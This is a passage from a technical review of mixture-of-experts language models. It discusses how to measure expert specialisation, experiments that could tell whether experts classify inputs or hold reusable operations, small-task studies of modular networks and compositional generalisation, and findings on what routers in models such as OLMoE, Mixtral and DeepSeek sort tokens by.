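Pᵢ lists the share of expert i's tokens in each category, and Q is the average of these lists over the layer's experts. KL(P ‖ M) is the sum of P(c) log₂ [P(c)/M(c)] over the categories. A score of 0 means the expert gets the same mix of categories as the layer, and 1 means the two mixes share no categories. The multiplication expert scores 0.61 when the categories are operations and 0.14 when they are notations.

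Small samples inflate this score. If five categories are equally common, an expert that has processed only one token also scores 0.61, whatever the token was. Herbst and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the average score an expert would get if it drew the same number of tokens at random from the layer's mix. The expert with one token would then score zero.

Their categories are groups of similar tokens from the model's vocabulary, ranging from 10 broad groups to 5,000 narrow ones. They apply the score both to the tokens an expert receives (routing specialisation) and to the tokens its output makes more likely (functional specialisation). The two scores can differ a lot. With 5,000 groups, the expert that closes brackets in LaTeX scores 0.065 for its inputs and 0.349 for its outputs. This may be partly because the groups ignore context, so a comma inside a formula counts the same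 as a comma in a novel. The functional score wouldn't distinguish the toy models either, because both give the same answers on familiar problems.

In *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), the difference in expert use between encyclopedia text and code was about 8,200 times what resampling within one domain would produce. That rules out chance, but experts would sort inputs by domain under both accounts, so the result doesn't favour either.

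Low scores can also mislead. Lasy and colleagues took the 20 features that best predicted the use of each expert and grouped them by meaning. An average expert's features fell into about 11 groups, both in OLMoE and in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Yet each expert received tokens from the different parts of a large text collection in proportions close to those of the collection as a whole. Domain purity would therefore miss most of this finer sorting.

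### Tests on which the accounts disagree

We need an input or a change to the model for which the two accounts predict different results. Herbst and colleagues themselves recommend ablations and tests on unfamiliar data before anyone relies on a label given to an expert.

| Test | Classification account | Transfer account | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out combinations | Accuracy collapses | Accuracy stays near its level on trained pairs | Shared layers do the transfer, or the test resembles training data |
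| Same operation in different surface forms | Each form needs its own weights | All forms need the same weights | Forms share weights because they enter the network in the same place |
| Ablation inside and outside the usual category | Damage stays inside | Damage follows the operation | Other experts compensate |
| Forcing an input through another category's expert | Fails even if the operation matches | Works if the operation matches | The expert can't read the input's form |
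| Retraining only the router on a new domain | Little gain | Most of the gain from full retraining | The model already knows the domain |
| Fixed random router | Learned routing helps only on trained categories | It also helps on held-out combinations | A random router still groups similar inputs |
| Matched dense model | Dense model does better on held-out combinations | Mixture does at least as well | No dense model matches both active and total size |
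| Tracking routes during training | Routes settle by category and transfer stays poor | Routes merge by operation as transfer improves | Collapse also merges routes |

### New combinations and new surface forms

A high score on held-out combinations shows that the model transfers, but not which part of it is responsible. One check is to compare the hidden states for XII × IV and 12 × 4 as they enter the multiplication expert. If they are almost identical, the transfer happened in earlier layers.

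It is also hard to know whether a combination is new to a language model, since a single web page on Roman arithmetic could have covered it. Small tasks avoid this problem because the experimenter controls the whole training set.

Failure on a held-out combination would also have several possible causes. Wang and colleagues fed models text with its words shuffled or reversed and found that the routers became less confident, as measured by their highest softmax weight. A held-out combination is much less strange than shuffled text, but the router might still bypass an expert that could have solved the problem.

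*Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) describes two other reasons a network might fail the test. It may have learned a general procedure but represent a new item in a form that the procedure can't use, or it may have learned only a separate pattern for each combination. Failing the test therefore doesn't show that the network lacks a general procedure.

To rule out the first explanation as a complete account, they first train the network on all the data, including the combinations later used for testing. They then freeze the weights and learn an on/off switch for each weight, with a penalty for leaving switches on. They train the switches only on the combinations that an ordinary training set would contain, so the penalty switches off the weights that those combinations don't need.

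For the notation task, this would mean training on all twenty pairs, then keeping only the weights that sixteen of them need. Together, those sixteen pairs use every notation and every operation, so a general procedure should survive and still solve XII × IV. A separate solution for multiplying Roman numerals would disappear. But the penalty might also remove parts of a general procedure that the sixteen pairs don't need.

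We could use the same switches to test whether different surface forms share weights. We could find the weights needed for multiplication in digits, turn them off, and test multiplication in number words. The patchwork model should mostly still work, because it stores a different procedure for words, while the single-rule model should fail. Both models send the two forms to the same expert, so observing this wouldn't be enough to tell them apart.

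Csordás and colleagues also directly measure the overlap between the weights that two tasks use. If each task needs 100 weights and they share 50, the overlap is 50 of the 150 weights used in total, or one third. But nobody knows how much overlap to expect from a good solution, so the researchers rely mainly on changes in accuracy. They also distinguish reuse from composition, because a network could combine its parts correctly while keeping several copies of the same part. Two separate copies of multiplication would be evidence against reuse, but one of them might still work on a new notation.

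### Removing and swapping experts

Suppose 90% of an expert's tokens come from legal text. The classification account predicts that disabling the expert will damage performance on legal text and do little elsewhere. Total damage is a poor test of this prediction, because disabling an expert has no direct effect on tokens it never processed. A fairer test takes only the tokens the router sent to the expert and compares the damage per token on the legal 90% with that on the other 10%.

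Other experts may make the damage from removing one harder to detect. If the next-ranked expert takes its place, it may do the same job, and the experts already running may also make up for the loss. Running the test with and without a replacement would show how much the replacement contributes.

Damage across many categories wouldn't prove that an expert holds a general operation, because disabling the multiplication expert would ruin multiplication in three notations in both toy models. To tell the models apart, we would have to disable smaller parts of the expert or test it on a held-out pair.

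Forcing an input through a different expert is more informative when a model has several experts that seem to do the same thing. Suppose one expert adds Roman numerals and another adds binary numbers. Each might hold a narrow rule, or load balancing might have divided a general operation between them. We can override the router, send a binary sum to the Roman expert, and give that expert's output the weight that the binary expert's would have had.

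*Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models* (2026) describes a related test that disrupts the learned routing and treats a large fall in performance as a sign that experts have distinct roles. But both accounts predict a large fall, since even a fully general addition expert can't multiply. A more useful test is to force the binary sum through either the Roman addition expert or a binary multiplication expert and compare the results. The transfer account predicts that the Roman addition expert will do much better.

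If the Roman expert fails, it may still contain a general way to add but be unable to read binary numbers in the form it receives them. To check this, we could train a small translation step in front of the expert, as long as that step is too simple to do the addition itself.

### Retraining the router alone

If experts hold general operations, a model might learn a new domain just by sending the domain's tokens to different experts. This can be tested by training only the router on the new domain and freezing the rest of the model. The transfer account predicts that this would bring most of the improvement of full retraining, while the classification account predicts that it would bring little.

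The closest published comparison uses LoRA, a method that trains small additions to a model's weights. *Router Sensitivity Under Lightweight Fine-Tuning Identifies Prunable Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports preliminary runs on a Qwen model in which adapting only the router gave a score of 29.31% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 28.13% for adapting all modules. The exam covers many subjects that were probably already in the model's training data, so better routing may only have improved access to what the model had learned. A clean test would need a domain where the model performs poorly before fine-tuning.

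Failure would also be ambiguous, because the frozen parts might not be able to represent the new domain. In *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026), a tool-use expert that had to learn new special tokens scored 20.3 when the layers that read and write tokens were frozen, and 46.4 when they were trainable. In the notation task, retraining the router couldn't make the single-rule model add in a fifth notation if no earlier layer could convert that notation into the common form.

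### Comparisons with other models

A model with a fixed random router learns everything except how to route. If a learned router does better than a random one only on trained categories, it has probably learned to sort inputs in a way that suits those categories. If it also does better on held-out combinations, that would suggest it has also learned to find reusable operations.

However, a fixed random router still tends to send similar hidden states to the same experts, and the earlier layers can adapt to its boundaries during training. A stricter control would draw a new random expert for each token. Equal performance on ordinary text would also prove little. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that different routing designs reached the same language-modelling quality, but still finds distinct roles for individual experts.

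Mittal and colleagues compare four models to locate the cause of a failure. The first is a single network, and the other three have modules. The second learns to route from the whole input, the third routes using only the label of the rule that applies, and the fourth is always given the correct module. If the fourth model succeeds where the second fails, the modular design can solve the task but training didn't find the right routing. The tests outside the training distribution don't directly test held-out combinations, because they use more widely spread numbers or sequences of different lengths.

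If a dense model trained on the same data fails on the same held-out combinations, the mixture's failure may not be due to its experts. The two models should also be about equally accurate on familiar problems, since otherwise the one that does better on the held-out combinations may just be better overall.

Matching a dense model to a mixture of experts in size is harder, because the dense model can have as many parameters as the mixture uses per token or as many as it stores, but not both. Herbst and colleagues mostly matched models by the number of parameters used per token. To check whether total size explained their findings, they also compared OLMoE with a dense model from the same family that had about the same total size.

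### Following the routes during training

We can compare changes in routing with changes in held-out accuracy by using saved copies of a model from different stages of training. If the transfer account is right, problems that need multiplication, whether written in digits, binary or words, should come to share experts at about the time the model starts to answer XII × IV correctly. If the classification account is right, routes may become very stable while held-out accuracy stays low.

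Routing can settle early in training. In the Amazon testbed, purity and the evenness of expert use stabilised after 25–30% of training, so copies of the model saved only in the later stages would miss most of the change in routing. The experts may keep learning long after that, which is another reason to measure held-out accuracy at every stage.

Routes can also merge because routing has collapsed, which load balancing is meant to prevent. *Routing Networks and the Challenges of Modular and Compositional Computation* (2019) reports cases of complete collapse, in which every input goes to the same module. All multiplication problems would then share an expert with all addition problems. A better sign of transfer is that routes merge for problems with the same operation and stay separate for problems with different operations. Even then, the routes might merge because earlier layers have learned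 a common form for quantities. Freezing the router before the routes merge and continuing to train the rest of the model would show whether held-out accuracy can improve without the change in routing.

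## What happens in small tasks where the correct decomposition is known?

Researchers who write the rules that generate a task's data know which operations a good solution would separate and which it would reuse. The networks in these experiments are far smaller than language models, and several have no router. But the tasks contain reusable operations, which Chen and colleagues' cluster theorem does not cover.

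### Two copies of the same addition

Csordás and colleagues studied whether ordinary networks use different weights for different operations, and whether they use the same weights each time they need the same operation. To find the weights that one operation needs, they use the on/off switches described earlier, which work as follows:

1. Each weight gets a score l, and its switch is on with probability σ(l) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˡ). All switches start with a probability of 0.9.
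2. At each training step, they draw the switches at random and set a weight to zero if its switch is off.
3. They run the network on examples of the chosen operation only and adjust the scores to reduce the error. A switch that jumps between on and off has no useful slope for gradient descent, so they use the slope of a smooth approximation.
4. A penalty proportional to the sum of the scores pushes down the score of any weight that the operation can do without.
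5. At the end, they keep the weights whose probability is above one half.

Each switch is either on or off, because an intermediate setting could rescale a weight and change what the network computes. Reversing the resulting settings removes the weights that the operation needs and keeps the rest.

In the test for separation, a network adds or multiplies two numbers below 100 and returns the last two digits of the result. Both operations use the same input and output units, and an extra input specifies which operation to perform. A feedforward network, in which each layer passes its output to the next, learned both operations perfectly. With only its addition weights, it still got every addition right but got every multiplication wrong, and it tended to add the numbers instead. With its addition weights removed, it got 13% of additions and 69% of multiplications right. The network had partly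 separated the two operations, although they shared many weights, especially near the input and output.

In the test for reuse, the network receives four numbers, a, b, c and d, and must return a + b and c + d, again keeping only the last two digits of each sum. Each pair has its own input and output units. The network could use the same adder for both pairs, since the operation and the range of numbers are the same. Csordás and colleagues tested a feedforward network, which received one pair at a time, and an LSTM, which processes its input over several steps and carries a memory from one step to the next.

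| Network | Weights removed | Correct on a + b | Correct on c + d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Those needed for a + b | 20% | 94% |
| Feedforward | Those needed for c + d | 92% | 21% |
| LSTM | Those needed for a + b | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM | Those needed for c + d | 99% | 2% |

Removing the weights for one sum, a + b or c + d, barely affected the other, so the networks seem to have learned addition twice. Some separation is unavoidable because the two pairs of numbers use different input and output units. When the researchers removed only the hidden-layer weights that a + b needed, the LSTM still got 97% of the c + d sums right, but the feedforward network got only 62%. With all the input and output weights restored as well, accuracy was around 90% on both sums, so the networks may also contain spare sets of weights for addition. The method therefore finds one set of weights that is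 enough for an operation, but others may exist.

The method does detect sharing where it exists. When Csordás and colleagues copied one pair's input and output weights to the other, both pairs reached the hidden layers in the same form, and the method found almost complete sharing there. They suggest that ordinary networks rarely achieve this by themselves because they can only move information through their weights, which usually change its form.

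Two copies of addition do no harm if both are fully trained. In *Block-Operations*, Dietz and Klakow (2024) tested a case where one is not. Their network receives two pairs of digits and returns the last digit of one of the sums. In training, the first pair covers every combination of digits, but the second always has one digit from 0 to 4 and the other from 5 to 9. The test uses the combinations missing from the second pair's training, which a network could solve by reusing what it learned from the first pair.

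Feedforward networks of every size scored 0%, worse than the 10% expected from guessing. This is possible because the training data contain a misleading pattern. For example, when the low number in the second pair was 2, the right answer in training was always 7, 8, 9, 0 or 1, but if the other number is also low, the right answer is from 2 to 6.

Dietz and Klakow then tried a network that divides its vectors into blocks and can copy a block unchanged from one position to another. The network can then more easily send the second pair to the weights that add the first. Average accuracy rose to 20.5%, and 25 of 240 runs reached 100%. With the best settings, 9 of 12 runs did. Easier copying made reuse possible, but in most runs the network still didn't learn it.

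The block network routes data by moving it to the weights that should process it, whereas a mixture-of-experts router chooses which weights will process a vector and leaves the vector's form unchanged.

### Combinations with weights of their own

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a task in which a network reads a command such as "jump twice" and must write the actions JUMP JUMP. In one version, training includes "jump" only on its own, while other verbs also appear in longer commands. The test uses longer commands that contain "jump". Lake and Baroni found that recurrent networks, including LSTMs, could handle new commands that differed little from those in training, but did poorly when training lacked a whole type of combination.

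Csordás and colleagues used SCAN for the test of general procedures described earlier. They trained an LSTM and a small transformer on all kinds of commands, including combinations with "jump", and then kept only the weights needed for the restricted training set, which lacked those combinations. Accuracy on the missing combinations fell sharply in both networks. In the LSTM, this pruning removed almost half of the output-layer weights for the JUMP action, which suggests that the network had learned separate patterns for when to output it.

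The surviving weights still did significantly better than a network trained only on the restricted commands, so the solution was not completely specific to each combination.

A test like this on school mathematics gave similar results. Transformers trained on easy, medium and hard problems of one type, such as differentiation or sorting, lost accuracy on the hard problems when they kept only the weights needed for the easy ones. The same rules apply at every level of difficulty, but even a general solution might need additional weights for longer expressions, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from SCAN.

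A network can also pass one test of generalisation without learning the underlying rule. Dietz and Klakow gave networks five variables and a rule that changes one of them at each step, such as "set E to A + 1 if C is greater than D, and to B + 1 otherwise". The network ran once per step, and training always used two steps. The table shows the average accuracy of the five best models of each type.

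| Network | 4, 6 or 8 steps | 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 100% | 18.7% |
| Transformer | 98.4% | 9.9% |
| Block network | 100% | 100% |

The ordinary networks handled sequences four times as long as those in training but usually failed on a single step. This can happen because the variables only have to be right after every second step, so the first pass can produce wrong values if the second corrects them. If Dietz and Klakow had tested only longer sequences with an even number of steps, all three designs would have seemed to have learned the rule.

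The block network had an advantage here because each variable arrived in its own block. When the researchers scrambled the variables across the blocks, it still did better than the feedforward network on average, but only one of 30 runs reached 100%.

### Given layouts and learned layouts

A neural module network builds a separate network for each question out of modules that each do one part of the work, much as a program calls functions. In *Systematic Generalization*, Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2019) compared such networks with more conventional ones. The models answered questions about images of scattered letters and digits, typically whether there is an A to the left of a B. The researchers trained the models on only some pairs of objects and tested them on all possible pairs. A model that has learned to find each object and to judge "left of" should be able to answer questions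 about new pairs.

Module networks generalised better than the others, but only when their modules were suitably arranged. In a tree layout, separate modules detect A and B, and another module compares their outputs. In a chain layout, each module processes the output of the one before it. Bahdanau and colleagues found that the tree layout was crucial on the hardest version of the task. Dividing the work into modules is therefore not enough if their connections don't match the structure of the problem.

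When the networks had to learn their own layout, or which words each module should respond to, they often learned arrangements that did not generalise. Bahdanau and colleagues conclude that modularity may have to be combined with explicit constraints or prior assumptions. Routers in mixture-of-experts models similarly have to learn from the prediction loss and the balancing pressure which experts to use.

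How much modularity helps also depends on the training data. *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (2021) compares a design that shares a single module at the middle stage with one that has a separate module for each sub-task, on the same kind of question. With five objects per image, both were almost perfect on new questions. With only two, fewer objects appeared together in training, and the design with separate modules did significantly better. On a harder set of images with new combinations of attributes, three versions of the module network scored 72.7%, 73.2% and 77.3%, so even the best was well short of complete transfer.

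### Routers that learn alongside their modules

Mittal and colleagues measured how much performance a system loses when it has to learn its own routing. In their simplest task, the input is a pair of numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a label c that selects a rule. The answer is

y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂

where each rule has its own α and β. One rule might give 2x₁ − x₂ and another x₁ + 3x₂. They also designed versions for attention and recurrent networks. The number of rules ranged from 2 to 32, and each modular system had as many modules as there were rules. In total, they trained about 20,000 models.

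Systems with the correct routing performed best in most comparisons. Systems that learned their routing usually beat a single network, but often only by a small margin. Correct routing helped most when there were many rules, and learned routing also fell furthest short of it in those cases. With only a few rules, a single network often did about as well or better.

The same pattern appeared on the less familiar inputs described earlier, which don't include held-out combinations. So a modular system can perform well below its potential because training divides the work poorly among its modules.

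One sign of this is collapse, in which some modules go unused. Mittal and colleagues measure the worst case with

collapse = 1 − R min p(m)

where R is the number of modules and min p(m) is the share of inputs handled by the least-used one. If four modules handle 25%, 25%, 0% and 50% of the inputs, the score is 1, the worst possible. Collapse grew with the number of rules. It was less severe when the router read only the rule label, but even then it didn't disappear.

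Mittal and colleagues suggest load balancing as a possible remedy, but balance alone doesn't produce a useful division. A router that chose modules at random would use them all equally, and none would specialise in any rule.

*Routing Networks and the Challenges of Modular and Compositional Computation* describes the opposite danger in networks that apply several modules in sequence, with a router choosing each one. In one illustration, three modules multiply their input by 3, 0.1 and 0.8. The router can apply up to three modules in a row, so these three modules can produce 19 different slopes.

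Suppose the true relationship is y = 2x, but noise puts one training point at (1, 2.4) and another at (1.1, 2.11). The router can fit the first point by multiplying by 3 and then by 0.8, for a slope of 2.4. It can fit the second by multiplying by 0.8 once more, for a slope of 1.92. Both fits are nearly perfect, but a new point close to the first will get about 2.4 when the answer should be about 2. Combining modules in new ways is useful only if the router's rule for choosing combinations also works on new inputs.

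A router that separates inputs too little can collapse, while one that separates them too finely can give almost every training example its own route. The researchers call this trade-off the flexibility dilemma. Routing by task label avoids the second problem because all examples of a task must take the same route.

Their experiments on CIFAR-100 used each of its broad groups of classes as a task. A single router that could apply any number of modules and had no task labels did no better than chance. Fixing the number of steps, or using a separate router for each layer, allowed some training methods to learn, but accuracy remained about 30% below that of systems that routed by task label.

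The routers in these experiments learned mostly by reinforcement learning and had to make a single hard choice at each step. Mixture-of-experts language models are easier to train because they add up the weighted outputs of several experts and use load balancing. The poor accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how well a current language model will train. The overfitting argument still applies to any router that can treat similar inputs differently.

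### Keeping irrelevant inputs away from a module

In *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024) study when a module will learn the reusable part of a task. One of their datasets has eight objects that differ in size, shape and colour. The input encodes each of these features as +1 or −1, and also has a unit for each object that is on only for that object. For each object, the network must produce some answers that depend on a single feature, such as turning left for red and right for blue, and an action unique to that object.

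The network can produce answers that depend on a feature, such as colour, by using either the feature itself or the name tags as a lookup table. Both methods work on the training data, but a new object's name tag contains no information about its colour.

Jarvis and colleagues define systematicity using rank, the number of independent directions in the data. The full dataset has rank 8 because every object has its own name tag, so a network must train on all eight objects to learn the full task. The features alone have rank 3. Systematic generalisation then means finding and learning such a lower-rank part of the task, which takes fewer examples.

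Three objects are enough to learn the feature part unless two of them are exact opposites, such as a large red square and a small blue circle. Opposites give a linear network the same information twice. Of the 56 ways to choose three objects from eight, 32 contain no opposites, so a random choice works 57% of the time. With four objects, 64 of the 70 choices work, or 91%. A network that learned the feature part separately would therefore probably need only half the objects.

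To find out whether training does this, Jarvis and colleagues solve the learning process exactly for linear networks with one hidden layer. The network learns a set of patterns that link directions in the input to directions in the output. The strength π of each pattern grows over time t according to

π(t) = (λ/δ) / [1 − (1 − λ/(δπ₀)) exp(−2λt/τ)]

Here λ measures how strongly the input and output vary together along the pattern, δ measures how much the input varies along it, π₀ is the starting strength and τ sets the time scale. Each pattern's strength starts close to zero and rises to λ/δ. In a dense network, the pattern that produces the feature-based answers depends on both the features and the name tags, so the network can't learn to use the features alone. Jarvis and colleagues prove that this happens for every dataset in the family they study.

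The proof's standard is strict, since any influence from the name tags counts as a failure. The eight-object example shows how small that influence can be. Let w be the weight from colour to the colour-based answer, with the name tags supplying the remaining 1 − w. Every value of w fits the training data, but training from small weights leads to the solution that minimises w² + 8(1 − w)², which is w = 8/9. If the network trained on only seven objects, its answer for the eighth would have the right sign and 5/6 of the right size, so it would still turn the right way despite not being fully systematic.

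Splitting the network into modules helps only if the split is complete, with one module for features and another for name tags. The solution is then fully systematic. If separate modules produce the two kinds of output but both receive the whole input, the name tags still influence the feature-based answers. Linear networks can't represent most of what a language model computes, so Jarvis and colleagues also tested a nonlinear network.

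The nonlinear network reads images of three handwritten digits side by side. It has 30 output units for identifying each digit separately and 1,000 for identifying the whole number, from 0 to 999. In a shared network, the error on separate digits couldn't fall fully until the error on whole numbers had fallen too. When separate halves of the network handled the two outputs, the half that identified single digits reached almost zero error on both training and test images. Neither output of the shared network did, nor did the half that identified whole numbers. The researchers chose this division, so the experiment doesn't show that a router would find it.

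### Which combinations training has to include

Even a well-designed module can't learn its role if it is trained on the wrong combinations. *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units* (Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) reports that Schug and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering modular solutions that generalize compositionally*, proved that in one kind of modular network, learning a linearly growing number of combinations can be enough to generalise to an exponentially growing number. For example, 20 modules that can each be on or off allow more than a million combinations. The combinations used in training must be connected.

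The notation task can illustrate why connection matters, although the theorem doesn't cover this task. Suppose that training used digits and binary only for addition and subtraction, and Roman numerals and words only for multiplication, division and remainders. Training would include every notation and every operation, but the two groups would never mix. A model could represent quantities one way in the first group and another way in the second without making any errors in training. It would then fail on XII + IV, even if it were perfectly modular within each group.

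Connecting four notations and five operations takes at least eight pairs, since each pair can attach only one new notation or operation to the group. The sixteen training pairs in the notation task easily meet this condition. But a connected training set doesn't force a network to use a common form, since the network could still fit it with sixteen separate solutions.

Sandbrink and colleagues describe this ambiguity as a known problem for mixtures of experts. Different ways of assigning tasks to experts can fit the data about equally well, so the loss does little to favour the useful one. They study a small network in which this problem becomes easier to solve. Its output is

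y = Σ cₚWₚx, summed over the pathways p

where each pathway has a weight matrix Wₚ and a gate cₚ, a single number that sets how much the pathway contributes. The network trains on one task for a while before switching to the next, with no label to identify the task. Two further conditions encourage specialisation. The gates learn much faster than the weights, and a penalty keeps the gates from becoming negative or growing without limit.

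After a task switch, the gates change before the weights do. If one pathway already suits the new task, its gate opens and the other closes, which protects the closed pathway's weights from being overwritten. More specialised weights make the gates change faster at the next switch. A comparison network without the fast gates and the penalty had to relearn each task in its weights after every switch.

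The researchers trained three pathways on tasks A, B and C, then switched to the sums A + B, A + C and B + C to test new combinations. The network with fast gates learned the sums much faster than the comparison network. It could approximate A + B by opening two gates instead of learning a new matrix. This is good evidence that the pathways are reusable. But the network still trained on the sums, so the test measures how fast it adapts, not whether it succeeds immediately on held-out combinations.

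Most language models train on shuffled text, so they don't get the long stretches of one task that help this network. Their routers also respond to each token, while this network's gates change only through training.

### From small tasks to language models

Transfer was most reliable in these experiments when researchers supplied something the usual loss doesn't, such as the right layout, a complete split between inputs or a way to copy data unchanged. A standard mixture-of-experts model lacks most of this help. Each expert receives the whole hidden state, which can include the subject and language of the text as well as the quantities in a calculation. The expert may come to depend on the subject or language if these usually occur with a particular operation in training.

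More varied data should weaken some of this dependence. In the example with name tags, eight objects gave a weight of 8/9 on the relevant feature. With ten features and 1,024 objects, the same calculation gives 1,024/1,025, so the name tags hardly matter. But this works only for cues specific to single examples. If multiplication occurs only with digits in training, more examples of the same kind won't teach an expert to multiply Roman numerals.

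The size of a network relative to its task may also matter. In another experiment by Csordás and colleagues, a network learned to recognise handwritten digits whose pixels were rearranged differently for each task. Only the first layer needed to change between tasks, yet the network shared little of the rest until it ran out of free weights. They also note that networks too small for their task tend to share more. A language model has to fit a huge amount of text with limited weights, which could lead it to reuse them. Adding experts gives it more weights and so could reduce reuse, though these small experiments can't show by how much.

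Transformers have an advantage over the networks that learned addition twice because they apply the same layer to every token. Two sums in different parts of a text can therefore use the same expert if their hidden states are similar enough. This works only within a layer. As Csordás and colleagues point out, a network can use one multiplier for both products in a × b + c × d, but in a × b × c it needs the result of the first multiplication before it can do the second. In a standard transformer, the second multiplication has to happen in a later layer, which has its own weights.

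Ordinary networks can also do well on new combinations without learning the expected parts. Dietz and Klakow cut images of handwritten digits into four strips and rearranged them in eight ways, leaving some digits out of some arrangements in training. After long training, the feedforward network scored 95.0% on the test, the transformer 97.7% and the block network 98.5%. The best block networks learned to put the strips back in order. The transformers seem to have averaged the four strips, which gives the same result in any order, and recognised digits from the average. A language model could handle some new combinations through a similar shortcut, even if none of its experts matched the operations researchers were looking for.

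## What do routers in language models sort their inputs by?

Ordinary text has no known decomposition like those in the small tasks, so researchers studying language models have mostly started from the router's choices and looked for what predicts them. The candidates include the word itself, its part of speech, its meaning, the subject of the text and what the model is about to write. The answer matters because a router that sorts by surface features will tend to send problems that need the same operation to different experts.

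### Words and parts of speech

Early work mostly found that routers sort their inputs by word. Xue and colleagues (2024) looked for routing patterns by topic, language and task in OpenMoE, an early open mixture-of-experts model. They found no coherent patterns of these kinds, as Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues recount in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025). OpenMoE's experts seemed tied to particular kinds of token, such as special characters and auxiliary verbs.

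Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024) report some hints of sorting by syntax in Mixtral, a model from the same period with eight experts per layer, in *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*. Mixtral's experts otherwise showed little specialisation. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, whose geometric analysis of routing came up earlier, think this is probably because the experts started as copies of one dense network.

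OLMoE showed clearer sorting by subject, and different kinds of text used markedly different sets of experts. But its router also tended to send the same token to the same expert whatever the context. Routing by token can produce both patterns. Suppose an expert receives only digits, and digits make up 20% of the tokens in mathematical text and 2% of those in novels. That expert will be used ten times as often on mathematical text, even though the router responds only to the token. Differences in expert use between domains therefore don't show that a router detects domains.

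Antoine and colleagues tested whether routers sort by part of speech (noun, verb, punctuation and so on). They ran 5,000 English sentences through six models and recorded which experts processed each token. For each part of speech, they found the k experts in a layer that handled the most of its tokens and measured their combined share. In OLMoE this share averaged 49%, compared with 12.5% if the router had spread the tokens evenly. In one layer of Phi-3.5-MoE, a Microsoft model, two of the 16 experts handled 85% of the punctuation.

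Comparison with an even spread is a weak test, because an expert that receives many tokens of every kind raises all of these shares. To avoid this problem, Antoine and colleagues also compared each expert's mix of parts of speech with the mix in the whole text, and again found differences in all six models.

They then trained a small network to predict a token's part of speech using only the list of experts chosen for it in each layer. It was correct for 75% of tokens in OLMoE and up to 89% in Phi-3.5-MoE. However, a simple rule that gives each word its most common part of speech is correct 91% of the time. The network could therefore have achieved these results even if the routes identified only the word, especially as the same words could occur in both the training and the test data. To test whether routing depends on the word itself or on its grammar or meaning, an experiment has to change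 one and keep the other the same.

### One word in two senses

Olson and colleagues compared router choices within about 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same sense in both sentences of some pairs and different senses in others, as when a person carries camping gear and sound carries over water. If a router responded only to the word, its choices for the two sentences would be equally similar in both kinds of pair.

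They tested six models with between 8 and 256 experts per layer. Models with fewer experts share more of them by chance, so the researchers corrected the overlap:

score = (o − k²/N) / (k − k²/N)

Here o is the number of experts that the two tokens share, k is the number active per token, N is the total, and k²/N is the number they would share on average if the experts were chosen at random. DeepSeek-R1, the largest model in the test, activates eight of its 256 routed experts per token, so the expected overlap is 64/256 = 0.25. Two tokens that share five experts score (5 − 0.25)/(8 − 0.25), or 0.61.

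In all six models, the overlap in experts was significantly higher when the word kept its sense, and the difference was largest in the middle layers. In a second test, which changed the word but kept the sentence, "glorious" shared more experts with "splendid" than with "notable", and this pattern also held in every model.

The effects were small, though, with average differences of about 0.06 or less. For DeepSeek-R1, that is at most half an expert out of eight. Two uses of a word in different senses keep most of the routing overlap found between two uses in the same sense.

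The prompts may also have made meaning more prominent than it is in ordinary text. Each prompt asked the model to define the word in its context and ended with that word, as the start of an answer. The model was then about to write a definition, which would differ for each sense of the word, so the router may have responded to the coming definition as much as to the word's meaning.

In the same work, Olson and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on DeepSeek-R1's hidden states just before routing. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that breaks hidden states into many features, of which few are active at once. While the model reasoned through a simulated science problem, one feature was active on the tokens "wait", "bet", "probably" and "attempt", which differ in spelling and grammar but can all express doubt or a second look at an answer. The router sent tokens with this feature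 mostly to a small group of experts. This was a qualitative case study of one model, but it suggests that a router can sort tokens by categories more abstract than words or subjects.

### The same experts in every subject

Routers don't seem to sort mainly by subject. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that routers send questions from different subjects, such as chemistry and law, to largely the same experts. They grouped the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, into nine domains. For OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B, they then averaged the weights that each model's router gave its experts over the questions in each domain.

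Each domain has a set of the k experts with the highest average weights, and the score for a pair of domains is the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two sets of eight with seven experts in common score 7/9, or 0.78. The average score was about 0.87 in all three models, although in one layer of the Qwen model it fell to 0.53.

They call the experts at the centre of this overlap a "standing committee". A candidate must be in the top k for more than 80% of the domains. The method then keeps the candidates that best combine a high average rank with a stable rank across domains. The committees had between one and five members. In one middle layer of OLMoE, two of the 64 experts received 30% of the routing weight, compared with the 3% they would receive if it were shared evenly. In a deep layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four experts received 70%.

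These numbers are hard to reconcile with load balancing, probably because Wang, Xu and colleagues by default recorded the routing only at the last token of each input. If the questions all end in a similar way, the model has much the same task at that token whatever the subject, which is to start its answer.

The committees also depend on the kind of text. Wang, Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis for DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 1,000 samples of web text in ten languages and again found small committees with a large share of the weight, but with mostly different members. In six of the 14 layers listed for both kinds of text, the two committees have no expert in common. An expert that every exam subject uses may therefore be specific to exam questions.

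The routing of individual tokens fits this interpretation. Question words, question marks and common words such as "the" and "in" went to committee members across domains, while technical terms were spread over many experts. Common words appear in every subject, so a router that sorted by word would also produce experts that serve every subject. Wang, Xu and colleagues conclude that specialisation is much less common than people believe, but their results may show only that experts don't specialise by subject.

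They also tested whether the committees matter by suppressing the committee's routing weights in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time and giving the rest of the weight to other experts. The share of correct MMLU answers fell from 39% to between 3% and 19%, and the model gave no answer in about a third of cases. They acknowledge that they didn't suppress other experts for comparison, so the drop could partly come from disturbing the layer, whichever experts were suppressed.

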